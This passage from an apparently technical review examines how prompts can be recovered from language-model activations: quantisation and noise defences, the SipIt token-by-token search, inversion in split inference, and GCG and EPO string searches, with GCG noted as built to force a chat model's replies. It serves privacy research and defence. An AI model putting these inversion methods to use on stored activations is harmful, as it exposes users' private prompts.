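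Von Strauss derives a condition under which rounding can't cause collisions. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2. With d coordinates, the whole activation moves by at most √d · δ/2, because the squares of d such movements add up to d · δ²/4. Two activations can each move that far towards the other, so the distance between them can shrink by at most √d · δ. If the separation margin m is larger than that, no two activations can meet:

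δ < m / √d

Llama-3.1-8B's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so √d is 64 and the quantisation step must be less than a 64th of the margin. This limits the largest coordinate, R, to about twice the margin at 8 bits and about an eighth of the margin at 4 bits.

Von Strauss finds that the 8-bit condition holds at every layer and the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions appear. This agreement is less exact than it looks, because the condition should use the smallest distance between any two prompts, and the percentile margin leaves out the closest pairs. For the Llama pair 0.620 apart, the 8-bit condition would require every coordinate to be below about 1.24. If the activations have a length of 100, a typical coordinate is about 1.6, which is above that limit.

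A collision can be unlikely even when the condition fails, because the condition covers the worst case, in which all 4,096 rounding errors push in the same direction. Two activations collide only if every coordinate rounds to the same value in both. Suppose they differ by 1% of a step in each coordinate, a distance 100 times too small for the guarantee. Each coordinate then has about a 99% chance of rounding to the same value in both, but the chance that all 4,096 do is about 10⁻¹⁸.

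The collisions at 4 bits therefore need another explanation, and the most likely one is the choice of step. Because R is the largest coordinate across all prompts, a few outliers can make the step very large. If one coordinate reaches 75 for some prompt, the 4-bit step is 10, and every coordinate smaller than 5 in absolute value becomes zero. In a layer where most coordinates are that small, rounding erases nearly everything except the outliers, and prompts with similar outliers collide. Von Strauss concedes that outliers may inflate the step and that using a separate scale for each coordinate could reduce the distortion.

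Bell used such a scheme on GPT-2 small, setting each coordinate's step from its own 99.5th percentile and clipping anything larger. Bell measured the distance between a prompt's actual continuation and the nearest of 500 alternatives, separately for the 128 directions to which predictions are most sensitive and for the rest of the activation. Between 16 and 4 bits, the median distance rose from 18.7 to 24.9 in the sensitive directions and from 43.5 to 47.6 in the rest. The distances rose because of rounding errors. If the errors on two activations are independent, they add about δ²/6 per coordinate to the squared distance on average, so rounding usually moves activations apart, though it can merge a few. Collisions are still possible, since these are medians, but the result suggests that the scale of the rounding matters as much as the number of bits.

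The bf16 baseline in the collision counts is already rounded. For coordinates between 1 and 2, the bf16 gap times 64 is 0.5, so the condition guarantees nothing for prompts less than 0.5 apart, even without further quantisation. Von Strauss reports near-collision rates at 4 bits that rise sharply in the last third of the network, but these rates add little information beyond the collision counts. Rounded activations are either identical or at least one step apart, so wherever the step is larger than 0.01, every pair within the loosest tolerance of 0.01 is an exact collision.

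### Added noise

Rounding changes an activation by a small and fairly predictable amount. Bell added random noise to activations to test whether a system could store them without revealing the prompts that produced them. In the simplest version, every coordinate receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker who knows the model then compares the noisy activation with the activations of 50,000 candidate prompts and picks the closest.

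Even large amounts of noise often failed to hide the prompt. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 numbers, noise with σ = 5 moves an activation by about 5 × √768, or 139. That is nearly three times the median distance of 47 to the nearest alternative continuation, and about six times what the half-margin guarantee allows. Yet the best attack still identified the right prompt 99.4% of the time at the middle layer. The reason is that random noise in 768 dimensions points almost entirely in directions that have nothing to do with the difference between two particular prompts. For two activations a distance r apart, the probability that the noise makes the wrong one look closer is

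Φ(−r / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r = 47 and σ = 5, this is about one in a million.

Bell also trained a neural network, the sequence inverter, to write out a prompt from its activations. The network received the layer 6 activations of GPT-2 small at every position of a 32-token prompt. Bell trained a separate version for each kind of noise and tested them on 500 prompts.

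| Noise | Prompts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Equal in every coordinate, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Scaled to each coordinate's effect on predictions, σ = 5 | 0% | 1.1% |

The inverter still recovered nearly every word under the equal noise, even though exact recovery fell from 94% to 22.6%. Exact recovery requires all 32 tokens to be right. If each token has a 95.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is only about 21%.

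The noise that defeated the inverter has a different variance in each coordinate. Bell's approximation ½ δᵀFδ for the effect of a small change on the prediction gives each coordinate i a sensitivity F_ii. Bell sets the noise variance in that coordinate to

(2K / d) · (1 / F_ii)

so each of the d coordinates contributes K/d to the expected change in the prediction, and the total is K. Coordinates that the prediction barely uses receive a lot of noise, and many of the differences between prompts lie in those coordinates. The attacker's 1.1% may reflect only a habit of guessing common words. Bell did not run the inverter on blank activations, which would have shown how much it gets right without any information.

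This noise also ruined the model's predictions. Bell measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in nats, between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the noise. For GPT-2 small it was between 9.53 and 13.61 nats, depending on the layer. Giving all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so the noisy model did about as badly as random guessing. In Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and two 14-billion-parameter models, the divergence was between 8.7 and 15.8 nats and varied by less than 3% across each model's layers. Bell attributes this consistency to the equal divergence per coordinate, but it could also mean that the noise destroyed the predictions almost completely at every layer.

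Bell looked for a compromise among 1,536 combinations of noise type, strength, model and layer. A combination counted as moderately useful if the noisy model's top prediction matched the original's at least half the time, and as moderately private if the best attack identified the prompt at most half the time. None met both criteria, even with the usefulness requirement lowered to 20% agreement. At 10%, three did, all in the first two layers of GPT-2 small. In Mistral-7B, equal noise with σ = 1 severely worsened predictions, by 7.12 nats, but an attacker choosing among 500 candidates still found the right prompt 93.6% of the time. All of these attackers chose from ordinary text, though, so the results don't show how many unusual strings would match a noisy activation equally well.

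One result depended heavily on the distance measure. Bell concentrated noise in 128 directions of Mistral's activations, chosen because prompts differ along them but predictions depend little on them. When this noise worsened predictions by about 7 nats, an attacker using Euclidean distance found the right prompt only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other noise that worsened predictions by a similar amount. But an attacker who knew which directions held the noise, and gave them almost no weight, found the right prompt every time. Most of the information separating the activations was still intact, even though Euclidean distance made them look confusable.

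## Recovering a prompt when the activation at every position is known

Bell trained a network to write out prompts from GPT-2 activations, and it recovered 94% of them exactly when the activations were clean. The network received the activation at every position, which makes the task far easier than having only the last-token state. Search algorithms that need no training have recovered every token from the same information in several tests.

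### One choice per position

Since each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, a searcher can recover a prompt one token at a time. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials.

Working one position at a time also demands less of the activations. A last-token state has to differ from that of every other string, but here an activation only has to differ from those of other continuations of one known prefix. Let π be the prefix and f(πv) the activation at the position of the next token, v. The margin that matters is

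Δ = the smallest ‖f(πv) − f(πv′)‖ over all pairs of different tokens v and v′

When Nikolaou and colleagues added 1,000 different tokens to the same prompts in GPT-2 small, the average margin was between 1.85 and 4.64, depending on the layer. Testing the full vocabulary would give smaller margins, and some prompts have margins below the average. Even so, the margin is probably still far above the rounding noise of 32-bit arithmetic.

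### How SipIt works

SipIt (Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates) needs the activations at every position after some layer, and the model's weights up to that layer. It starts with an empty prefix and does the following at each position:

1. It picks a token it has not tried yet and runs the model on the recovered prefix followed by that token.
2. It measures the distance between the resulting activation and the target activation at that position.
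3. If the distance is within the tolerance ε, it accepts the token, adds it to the prefix and moves on to the next position.
4. Otherwise it crosses the token off and picks another.

Since SipIt never tries a token twice, it must reach the correct one eventually, and the order of the guesses affects only the speed. To choose a good order, SipIt puts an adjustable vector, which doesn't have to match any token in the vocabulary, in place of the unknown token. It calculates which small change to the vector would bring the model's activation closer to the target, makes that change, and then tries the token whose vector is nearest. After every 50 guesses, it moves the adjustable vector back onto the nearest untried token to keep it from drifting.

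### A tolerance that is too wide

Suppose the searcher has recovered "the shop opens at", the correct next token is "nine", and the activations for "nine" and "ten" are 0.8 apart. With a tolerance of 0.3, only "nine" passes. With a tolerance of 1, both pass, and SipIt accepts whichever it tries first. If it tries "ten" first, it cannot detect the error at that step.

After this mistake, SipIt computes every later activation from a prefix that contains "ten", while the targets come from a prompt that contains "nine", so even the correct next token may fall outside the tolerance. If no token passes at a position, the algorithm as Nikolaou and colleagues print it adds nothing to the prefix and continues the search with a prefix that is one token short.

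The tolerance must also be at least as large as the numerical noise, or the correct token may fail. It is hard to choose because the searcher doesn't know Δ. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest either setting the tolerance from activations of known text or starting low and raising it only when no token passes. If the increases are small, the second method amounts to choosing the closest token, which is the correct one whenever the noise is below half the margin.

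Thomas, Zahran and colleagues had already recovered prompts one token at a time in *Hidden No More* (2025). According to Nikolaou and colleagues, that paper's algorithm uses a language model to rank the candidates and scores the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. They consider this a disadvantage because SipIt can stop at the first match. But a search that scores every token can choose the closest one, which avoids the error of accepting the first token that is merely close enough.

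### What the tests found

SipIt recovered every token in every test that Nikolaou and colleagues report. The main ones were these:

| Model | Prompts | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random tokens | 28 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 prompts of 100 tokens from web text like its training data | 146 s |
| GPT-2 | 50 prompts of 100 tokens from Wikipedia | 129 s |
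| GPT-2 | 50 prompts of 100 random tokens | 107 s |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 112 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 549 s |

Recovering the three sets of 100-token prompts alone required 15,000 correct choices. Prompts made of random tokens took the least time, and Nikolaou and colleagues suspect that the activations of ordinary sentences lie close together, which gives the search less guidance. For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the search took only slightly longer from the last layer than from the first.

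In the tests on 4-bit models, SipIt tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position, or around 60 tokens for Mistral and 270 for Llama, whose vocabulary is four times as large. Whether these tests are evidence that SipIt tolerates quantisation noise, as Nikolaou and colleagues present them, depends on which model checked the guesses. If SipIt ran the same 4-bit model that produced the targets, as their description suggests, the correct token would reproduce its target almost perfectly, leaving little noise to tolerate. The tests would then show that a quantised model still gives distinguishable activations to different continuations of a prefix. A test of robustness would take the targets from the 4-bit model and check the guesses with the full-precision one.

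Nikolaou and colleagues compared SipIt with two other methods on the 100 short GPT-2 prompts. One was SipIt with the guesses in random order. It also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds on average, about 140 times as long. SipIt's accuracy therefore comes from the position-by-position procedure, and the adjustable vector only makes it faster.

The other method had an accuracy of 0% after an average of 6,133 seconds. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to find short texts that make a model do something, such as produce an image like a given one. The method keeps one adjustable vector for each token of the text. At each step, it finds the real token nearest to each vector, calculates how to improve the text made of those tokens, and applies that change to the adjustable vectors. Small changes can therefore add up until a vector is nearer to a different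 token. After a fixed number of steps, the method returns the nearest tokens.

Wen and colleagues counted any text that worked as a success, since they had no original to recover. The texts they found mix real words with gibberish. A prompt for a picture of a campfire under the night sky, for example, includes "milkyway" and "campfire". Nikolaou and colleagues kept the method but changed its goal to matching the target activations. They let it run for a number of steps equal to a quarter of the prompt length times the vocabulary size, or about 250,000 steps for 20 tokens. The method still adjusts all the positions together, so a wrong token near the start changes the activations at every later position and may make a correct token there look wrong. The score of 0% therefore mainly shows how much a search loses when it ignores the order of the tokens, and is weak evidence about gradient methods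 in general.

### The theorem and the algorithm need different inputs

The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues is about the last-token state, while SipIt requires the activations at every position. They connect the two by noting that the model computes the last-token state from the activations at all positions of an earlier layer. Two prompts with identical activations at every position would therefore have identical last-token states, which the theorem rules out almost surely. So a full set of activations belongs to only one prompt, but this argument provides no method for recovering the prompt from a single vector, which they leave to future work.

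Bell mistakenly describes SipIt as working from the last-token state. The mistake is easy to make because Nikolaou and colleagues draw broader conclusions than their experiments support. In their view, storing or transmitting hidden states amounts to handling the user's exact words, so the same data-protection rules should cover hidden states and prompts. Their tests support this for a system that stores a vector for every token, but only the theorem applies to a system that keeps a single vector per document.

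Słowikowski and Majewski make a similar slip. They separate the two cases when discussing earlier work, but later say that their own position-by-position method applies directly to services that return embeddings, the vectors that search engines use to compare texts. Many of these services return one vector for a whole text, which the method can't use.

### A continuous stand-in for each token

To study how this kind of search fails, Słowikowski and Majewski built one that is easier to observe than SipIt. They ran it on the last-layer activations of GPT-2 small, mostly for the first 10 tokens of web pages from the C4 collection. Like SipIt, it recovers one token at a time and puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token. SipIt tests a real token after every adjustment, whereas their method tests real tokens only after it has finished adjusting the vector.

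The method adjusts the vector until the mean squared error between the model's activation and the target falls below 10⁻⁴ or it reaches the step limit. Then it lists the tokens nearest to the vector, runs the model on each in turn, and accepts the first one that reproduces the target within the tolerance. If none does, it takes the nearest token. The table shows the results for different limits on the number of steps and the length of the list. The similarity score compares the characters of the two texts and gives partial credit.

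| Setting | Text | Steps | Tokens on the list | Prompts | Exact match | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 100 | 10.0% | 0.711 |
| Fast | C4 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 0.800 |
| Baseline | C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 0.918 |
| High accuracy | C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 0.994 |

Exact match requires all 10 tokens to be right, so a small error rate per token produces a much larger error rate per prompt. If each token had the same independent chance of being right, an exact-match rate of 66.9% would mean about 96% accuracy per token, and 97.5% would mean about 99.7%.

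More than half of the rise from 66.9% to 97.5% may come from extra steps. The high-accuracy setting used a longer list, but it also doubled the number of steps. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the longer list and argue that more steps don't help with the tokens that fail. However, when they kept the list at 2,000 tokens and varied only the steps, exact match rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000. The exact share due to steps is uncertain because the runs used different numbers of prompts.

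### Errors that come from the search

Recovery could fail because the activation is ambiguous, so that a wrong token fits it as well as the right one, or because the search missed the right token. Słowikowski and Majewski's results point clearly to the second cause.

After the method chose each token, they ran the model on it, measured the remaining mean squared error against the target, and added up these errors along the prompt. For prompts recovered exactly, the total stayed around 10⁻¹¹, which is about the limit of the arithmetic. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising, ending about ten orders of magnitude higher. The wrong tokens' activations were therefore far from the target. Ten orders of magnitude in mean squared error is about five in distance. In GPT-2 small, a mean squared error of 10⁻¹¹ is a Euclidean distance of about 0.0001, and an error of 0.1 is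 a distance of about 9.

This also explains why the method chose the wrong tokens. A token that far from the target would fail any reasonable tolerance, so the method probably chose it only because nothing on its list passed, which means the correct token wasn't on the list. Słowikowski and Majewski report that the correct token is rarely far from the top of the list when an error occurs. They must mean near the top relative to the full vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or be describing runs with shorter lists, because a correct token among the 2,000 would have passed the test. A list of the whole vocabulary would always contain the correct token, but the list in the high-accuracy setting covered only a fifth of the vocabulary.

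They also ran the published SipIt code on 100 of the same prompts, and it recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own method recovered 73% in the baseline setting, at 17.8 seconds per token, and 96% in the high-accuracy setting, at 30.6 seconds per token. SipIt recovered every prompt with the same model and text, so the activations must have contained enough information to identify every token.

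An error also makes later errors more likely, because the method then computes activations from a prefix that contains a wrong token. In the baseline run, the method failed on about 149 of 450 prompts and chose 542 wrong tokens in total, or between three and four per failed prompt.

Of the 542 errors, 417 were on tokens that begin with a space, which in GPT-2's vocabulary marks the start of a word. The tokens it missed most often were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the layout of the embedding table, which lists the vector the model assigns to each token. The vectors for common function words are close to many others, so the adjustable vector has to be very precise to identify the right one. The vectors for names, digits and technical terms are farther from their neighbors. They infer that unusual text, such as a randomly generated password, may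 be easier to recover than ordinary prose. SipIt's shorter times on random tokens fit this idea, though neither group tested it directly.

The explanation is plausible, but the error counts only weakly support it. "The" and the comma are among the most common tokens in English, and most English words start with a space, so these tokens would top the list even if every token were equally hard to recover. Error rates for each kind of token would be more informative. Some of the 542 errors were also caused by an earlier mistake, so they are poor evidence of how hard the token itself was to recover.

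*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also reports similar errors. In one recovered passage, "was filmed in support of the song" became "is filmed for supports of The song", and "shot" became "shoot". Many of the wrong tokens are other forms of the right word or other function words, as one would expect if the search chose a token with a nearby embedding.

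### Recovering a prompt from a model split between machines

Large models need more memory than most people's computers have, so some systems split a model among several participants. Each participant runs a few layers and passes the activations for the whole prompt to the next. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied how much of the prompt a participant could recover from the activations it receives. The experiments mostly used Llama-65B split among four participants, where the last participant receives activations that have passed through 60 layers.

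Their method begins with an adjustable vector for every token and adjusts them all together until the activations are close to the target. It adds a penalty that pulls each vector towards the nearest real token. Then it goes through the prompt from left to right in a step they call activation calibration. For position j, with the tokens x̂₁ to x̂ⱼ₋₁ already chosen, it picks

x̂ⱼ = the token t in the list that minimises ‖F(x̂₁, …, x̂ⱼ₋₁, t)ⱼ − Aⱼ‖²

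Here F is the part of the model before the participant, the subscript j marks the activation at position j, and Aⱼ is the target activation there. The list has up to 20 tokens, made up of the ten nearest to the adjusted vector and the ten most likely next words according to Llama-7B, a smaller language model. Qu and colleagues added the predictions because prepositions such as "of" and punctuation marks were often not among the ten nearest tokens, which matches what Słowikowski and Majewski found in GPT-2.

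Calibration always takes the closest token on the list, so it needs no tolerance and always gives an answer. Qu and colleagues prove that it would recover the whole prompt if the list contained the full vocabulary. Their proof assumes that no other token gives exactly the same activation, an assumption the injectivity theorem later justified. They consider the full search intractable, while Nikolaou and colleagues describe the same number of trials as linear. These assessments differ mostly because each trial takes far longer on 60 layers of a 65-billion-parameter model than on GPT-2 small.

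With the short list, the method recovered 88.4% of the tokens in 150 airline reviews. Three earlier methods recovered between 0.4% and 22.8% from the same starting point. When Qu and colleagues replaced parts of their method with simpler versions, the share of recovered tokens fell:

| | Choose the token nearest to each vector | Calibrate against the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 38.5% | 65.1% |
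| With the penalty | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Accuracy was lower for participants further along the model. With five participants, it fell from 93.2% after 16 layers to 87.5% after 64. Their proof shows that a full search would be exact at any depth, so the decline comes from the search being incomplete. The method also worked without perfect knowledge of the model. When the participants used a version with small fine-tuned additions that the attacker couldn't see, the method estimated these along with the prompt and still recovered between 85% and 90% of the tokens.

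The errors behave differently from those in GPT-2. Qu and colleagues print a recovered review that starts with a garbled line, where the flight number "JP650" has become "pp250", and then continues without a mistake for more than a hundred words. A wrong prefix moves the later activations away from their targets, but the correct token's activation can still be closer than those of the other 19 tokens on the list. SipIt, with a strict tolerance, would probably have stopped finding matches after the first wrong token.

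The garbled flight number also suggests that distinctive details are not always the easiest part to recover. Qu and colleagues recovered 66% of names and other key terms completely, compared with 88.4% of single tokens. But a name often has several tokens, and all of them must be right. If names had three tokens on average and each token was right 88.4% of the time, the method would recover about 69% of names, so names seem about as hard to recover as other words.

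### Do close activations imply close meaning?

Qu and colleagues use an argument about meaning to explain why the penalty works. Let x be the original prompt, v̂ the adjusted vectors and X a real text whose token vectors are close to v̂. The activations for X should then be close to those for v̂, which the search has made close to those for x. The activations for X should therefore be close to those for x, which Qu and colleagues say is "only possible" if X and x have similar meanings.

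Every step except the last is reasonable. The distance between the activations for X and x is at most the sum of the other two distances, so it must be small if both of those are. The last step, the link to meaning, is presented without evidence, and whether it holds depends on what "close" means.

If the activations for X and x are closer than the margin Δ at every position, the two texts must be identical. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the first tokens must be the same. Given the same first token, the second activation depends only on the second token, so the second tokens must also be the same, and so on to the end. This argument requires no assumption about meaning.

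Under a looser standard for "almost identical", two prompts can have almost identical activations and opposite meanings. Qu and colleagues measure the distance over all positions together. If two 100-token medical notes differ only in the last word, "positive" in one and "negative" in the other, their activations are identical at the first 99 positions. All of the distance comes from the last position, so the total can be small. A faithful paraphrase of one of the notes would usually have different tokens from early on, so its activations would differ at most positions and it would probably be further from the original.

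The closest prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found in natural text were code snippets that differed by a few newlines. These snippets share both their wording and their meaning, so we can't tell from them which of the two keeps the activations close. A better test would compare each prompt with a paraphrase and with a copy that has one crucial word changed.

Qu and colleagues describe many input vectors that produce activations similar to the target but correspond to meaningless text. These vectors lie between real tokens, and the nearest real text may have quite different activations, so they aren't a direct counterexample. They do give a simpler explanation of why the penalty helps, which is that it keeps the search close to real tokens, where the activation of the adjusted vector better predicts the activation of the token that replaces it.

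## Searching for text that matches a single activation

SipIt's token-by-token procedure doesn't work with only one activation. Someone searching for matching text then has to take a whole string, measure how close its activation is to the target, and change the string to bring the activation closer. Some methods edit one string many times, and others train a model to write matching text directly.

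### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in 2023 to find strings that make a chat model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. Later researchers kept the search and replaced the phrase with a target activation. For a target h, De Schamphelaere and colleagues score a string x by its best position:

s(h, x) = the largest value of cos(h, f(x)ₜ) over all positions t

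Here f(x)ₜ is the activation at the t-th token. GCG starts from an arbitrary string and repeats four steps:

1. It runs the model on the current string and computes the gradient gᵢ at each position i, which is the direction in which a small change to that position's input vector would raise the score fastest.
2. For each position and each token v in the vocabulary, it estimates the gain from putting v there as gᵢ · (e_v − e_old), where e_v and e_old are the input vectors of the new and old tokens. It shortlists the tokens with the highest estimates.
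3. It makes a batch of new strings, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on every string in the batch, measures the true score, and continues from the best one.

The fourth step is necessary because the gradient only predicts the effect of tiny changes, and replacing one token with another is a large change. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used strings of 32 tokens with 512 shortlisted tokens per position, which allows 16,384 swaps. They ran the search for 150 iterations and tried 512 of these swaps in each.

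The goal can be anything that depends smoothly on the activations. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) used GCG to find pairs of tokens whose last-layer activations had a chosen cosine similarity. They started with the same token twice and replaced the second until the cosine fell within a given range. In each of six models, they collected 12 pairs for each of 17 ranges between 0.1 and 0.95. That search changes only one position. With 32 positions, the best token for one depends on all the others, so GCG can reach a string that no single swap improves, even though changing two tokens together would.

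### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG strings usually look like gibberish, since nothing in the score favours readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for unlikely text and called the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It searches for a string that maximises

s(h, x) − β · NLL(x)

NLL(x) is the average of −ln p over the string's tokens, in nats, where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. EPO keeps several strings at once, each with its own weight β, so one run produces strings ranging from more readable ones with weaker matches to garbled ones with stronger matches.

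De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran EPO with weights of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.37. Its strings had an average negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 4.91 nats per token under Qwen3.6-27B, while GCG's averaged 13.22, about the level of random tokens. A typical token therefore had a probability of about 1 in 136 in an EPO string and about 1 in 550,000 in a GCG string. The same model averages 0.69 bits per byte on ordinary English web text, or roughly 2 nats per token if a token has four or five letters. EPO's strings are thus far more natural than GCG's but still much stranger than prose. A low NLL doesn't guarantee good text, since, as *ContextBench* (2025) notes, very low values can come from simple repetition.

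The penalty also makes the search more likely to get stuck. Suppose a string contains "San Francisco", but "New York" would match the target better. Swapping one word gives "New Francisco" or "San York", which are both unlikely and may not match any better, so EPO rejects them and never reaches "New York". Thompson and colleagues identify this as a weakness of all methods that swap single tokens. *ContextBench*, which tests ways of editing text to trigger a chosen feature, adds two methods that change several tokens at once. The first uses a language model to generate variations of the current strings. The second keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and rewrites the rest with a model that can fill gaps in text.

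### Sampling the tolerance set

GCG and EPO return one string or a few, but Huang and colleagues wanted to see the whole tolerance set. There are too many possible inputs to try, so their method, InversionView, trains a second model, a decoder, on activations paired with the texts that produced them. Given a new activation, the decoder writes many candidate texts, and the researchers run these through the original model to see which produce activations within the tolerance.

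Besides letter counting, Huang and colleagues used the method to study how small models add three-digit numbers, recall facts and work out which person in a sentence receives something. When the sampled texts differ in a detail, the activation doesn't determine that detail at the chosen tolerance. *InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) extends the approach to larger models, also by generating ordinary text with activations near the target. But a decoder trained on ordinary text mostly writes ordinary text, so its samples probably leave out the gibberish strings that a token search can find.

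### A model trained to write the match

De Schamphelaere and colleagues started from the same idea but changed what the decoder learns. Their Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM) begins as a copy of Qwen3.6-27B. They add the target vector to the activation of a placeholder token in its prompt, after the second layer. They first trained the model to write text that matches a given vector, using 8 million examples. Half of the examples paired activations with the 8 to 64 tokens that produced them. The other half paired feature directions, which are vectors that a separate analysis had identified as representing some property of text, with passages that activate them strongly.

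The second stage was reinforcement learning. For each target, the MAEM generated eight texts, the original model processed them, and training made the texts with higher cosines more likely. Over 300 rounds, the MAEM generated about 4.9 million texts. The reward depends only on the activation, so a text about something else gets the same reward as the original if its activation has an equally high cosine with the target.

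De Schamphelaere and colleagues report centred cosines for a set of 400 target activations, a set of 486, and the 64 of those 486 on which they also ran the much slower token searches.

| Method | 400 targets | 486 targets | 64 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.80 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| MAEM, best of 64 texts | 0.87 | 0.850 | – |
| Best match in 10 million tokens of web text | 0.60 | 0.572 | 0.562 |
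| EPO | – | – | 0.396 |
| GCG | – | – | 0.390 |
| Untrained copy, best of 8 texts | – | 0.191 | – |

The web-text figure for the 64 targets follows from the reported differences. A single MAEM text beat the best web passage on 92% of the 486 targets.

Web text got closer as the sample grew, by about 0.025 for each doubling from 1.25 to 10 million tokens. If that rate continued, the closest passage in about 2 billion tokens would match as well as one MAEM text, and the closest in about 20 billion would match as well as the best of 64. De Schamphelaere and colleagues decline to extrapolate, and the rate could well slow. But large models train on collections much larger than 20 billion tokens, which may contain many ordinary passages as close to these activations as the MAEM's texts.

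GCG and EPO did worse than reading web text. This may be partly because they searched on the plain cosine while the table gives centred scores, although the MAEM also trained on the plain cosine. Each search started from only one random string per target. More starts or steps might have helped, but the searches were already slow. GCG took 274.5 seconds of GPU time per target and EPO took 932, while the MAEM wrote 64 texts in 3.35 seconds, not counting its training.

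Token searches can do well when the goal is easier. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that EPO found strings that activated features of GPT-2 small more strongly than any of 24,576 prompts from a dataset. A feature's activation is a single number, and a string can make it large in many ways. To match a whole activation from Qwen3.6-27B, a string has to produce 5,120 numbers that are all close to the target's. De Schamphelaere and colleagues mention an earlier comparison on feature directions in which GCG beat a MAEM, though with a different version of the model.

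### What survives in the matched text

The MAEM's texts read like normal prose. Gemma-4-31B, an unrelated model, assigned them a slightly higher probability per token than the source passages. So the mismatches in meaning don't come from the kind of gibberish that token searches produce.

Some matches keep the meaning of the source text. One source passage gives advice on essay writing and ends "Context is extraordinarily necessary in any such project. In". The best MAEM text for it ends "Context is fundamental when writing any such paper. In" and scored 0.92.

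Other matches keep the subject but change the claim. The passage on the 2008–2009 financial crisis describes it as a good test of how a fund manager copes with a falling market. In the MAEM text that mentions the same crisis, the complaint is that a data window leaves it out. Both then continue with "Additionally", as do the versions about the 2020 recession. All these texts contain a remark about a severe market shock in an investment argument, followed by the start of another point, but the shock and the claim about it vary.

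The MAEM's text can also be in a different language from the target. For a Czech passage about numbers filling the screens of early computer terminals, the MAEM generated mostly Polish text about lines of text on computer terminals in the 1970s. This text scored 0.83, while the best match in 10 million tokens of Czech scored 0.66. A language classifier recognised 60% of the MAEM's best texts for Czech targets as Czech, compared with 85% of the best passages from the Czech corpus. For Greek, the shares were 36% and 84%. De Schamphelaere and colleagues can't tell how many of the unrecognised texts are actually in another language and how many are classifier errors on short texts.

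For a line of Python that computes numbered features of biological sequences, the MAEM generated a numbered list of gene features in English, which scored 0.71. The generated text kept the biological subject and the sense of working through a list, but not the programming language.

EPO's strings preserve much less. In these two examples, the only clear link to the source passage is its last word. For the financial-crisis passage, which ends in "Additionally", the best string includes "Additionally, structures statiques" and scored 0.54. For the breast-milk passage, which ends in "contained", the best string includes "a transition zone containing both Tropical species" and scored 0.32.

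### A target that no text produced

The targets so far came from real passages, so each one has at least one string that matches it exactly. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) searched for strings that match an artificial target. The injectivity theorem implies that two different strings almost surely don't produce the same vector, but it doesn't imply that any string produces an artificial one.

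Akar built the target from a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. This vector was the average difference between activations on German and on English question-and-answer texts, and adding it makes the model answer in German. Akar scaled it by 1.0 or 2.0 and added it in four layers at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Akar then used GCG to search for a 20-token suffix to the user's message that would produce the same activations at those positions without the intervention. The loss was the squared distance to the target, summed over positions and layers.

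For comparison, Akar optimised a continuous suffix of 20 adjustable vectors, each like the one SipIt uses. The table gives the share of 30 English prompts that the model then answered in German.

| Model and strength | Discrete suffix | Continuous suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 1.0 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.0 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2.0 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.0 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

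Akar concludes that the restriction to real tokens makes the search less effective. The results at strength 1.0 support this, but at strength 2.0 in Qwen, the discrete suffix did better than the continuous one, which often made the model return nothing. A likely explanation is that the discrete suffix gets only part of the way to the target, so a target that is too strong still steers the model by about the right amount, while the continuous suffix reaches the target and steers the model too strongly. In Gemma, adding the steering vector itself at strength 2.0 worked on 90% of the prompts, so even a perfect match would probably not have worked on all of them.

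Replacing each continuous vector with the nearest real token produced no German answers. Qu and colleagues had more success with this step, but they used a target at every position and a penalty that kept the vectors close to real tokens.

Matches at similar distances can also have different effects. Akar trained one suffix for Gemma on 20 prompts at once, and it produced German answers on 73.3% of 30 new prompts. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through, and the search continued from the rewritten version. The resulting suffix worked on 96.7% of the new prompts, although the final loss was about the same. These are single runs, but they suggest that the squared distance does not capture everything that matters for behaviour.

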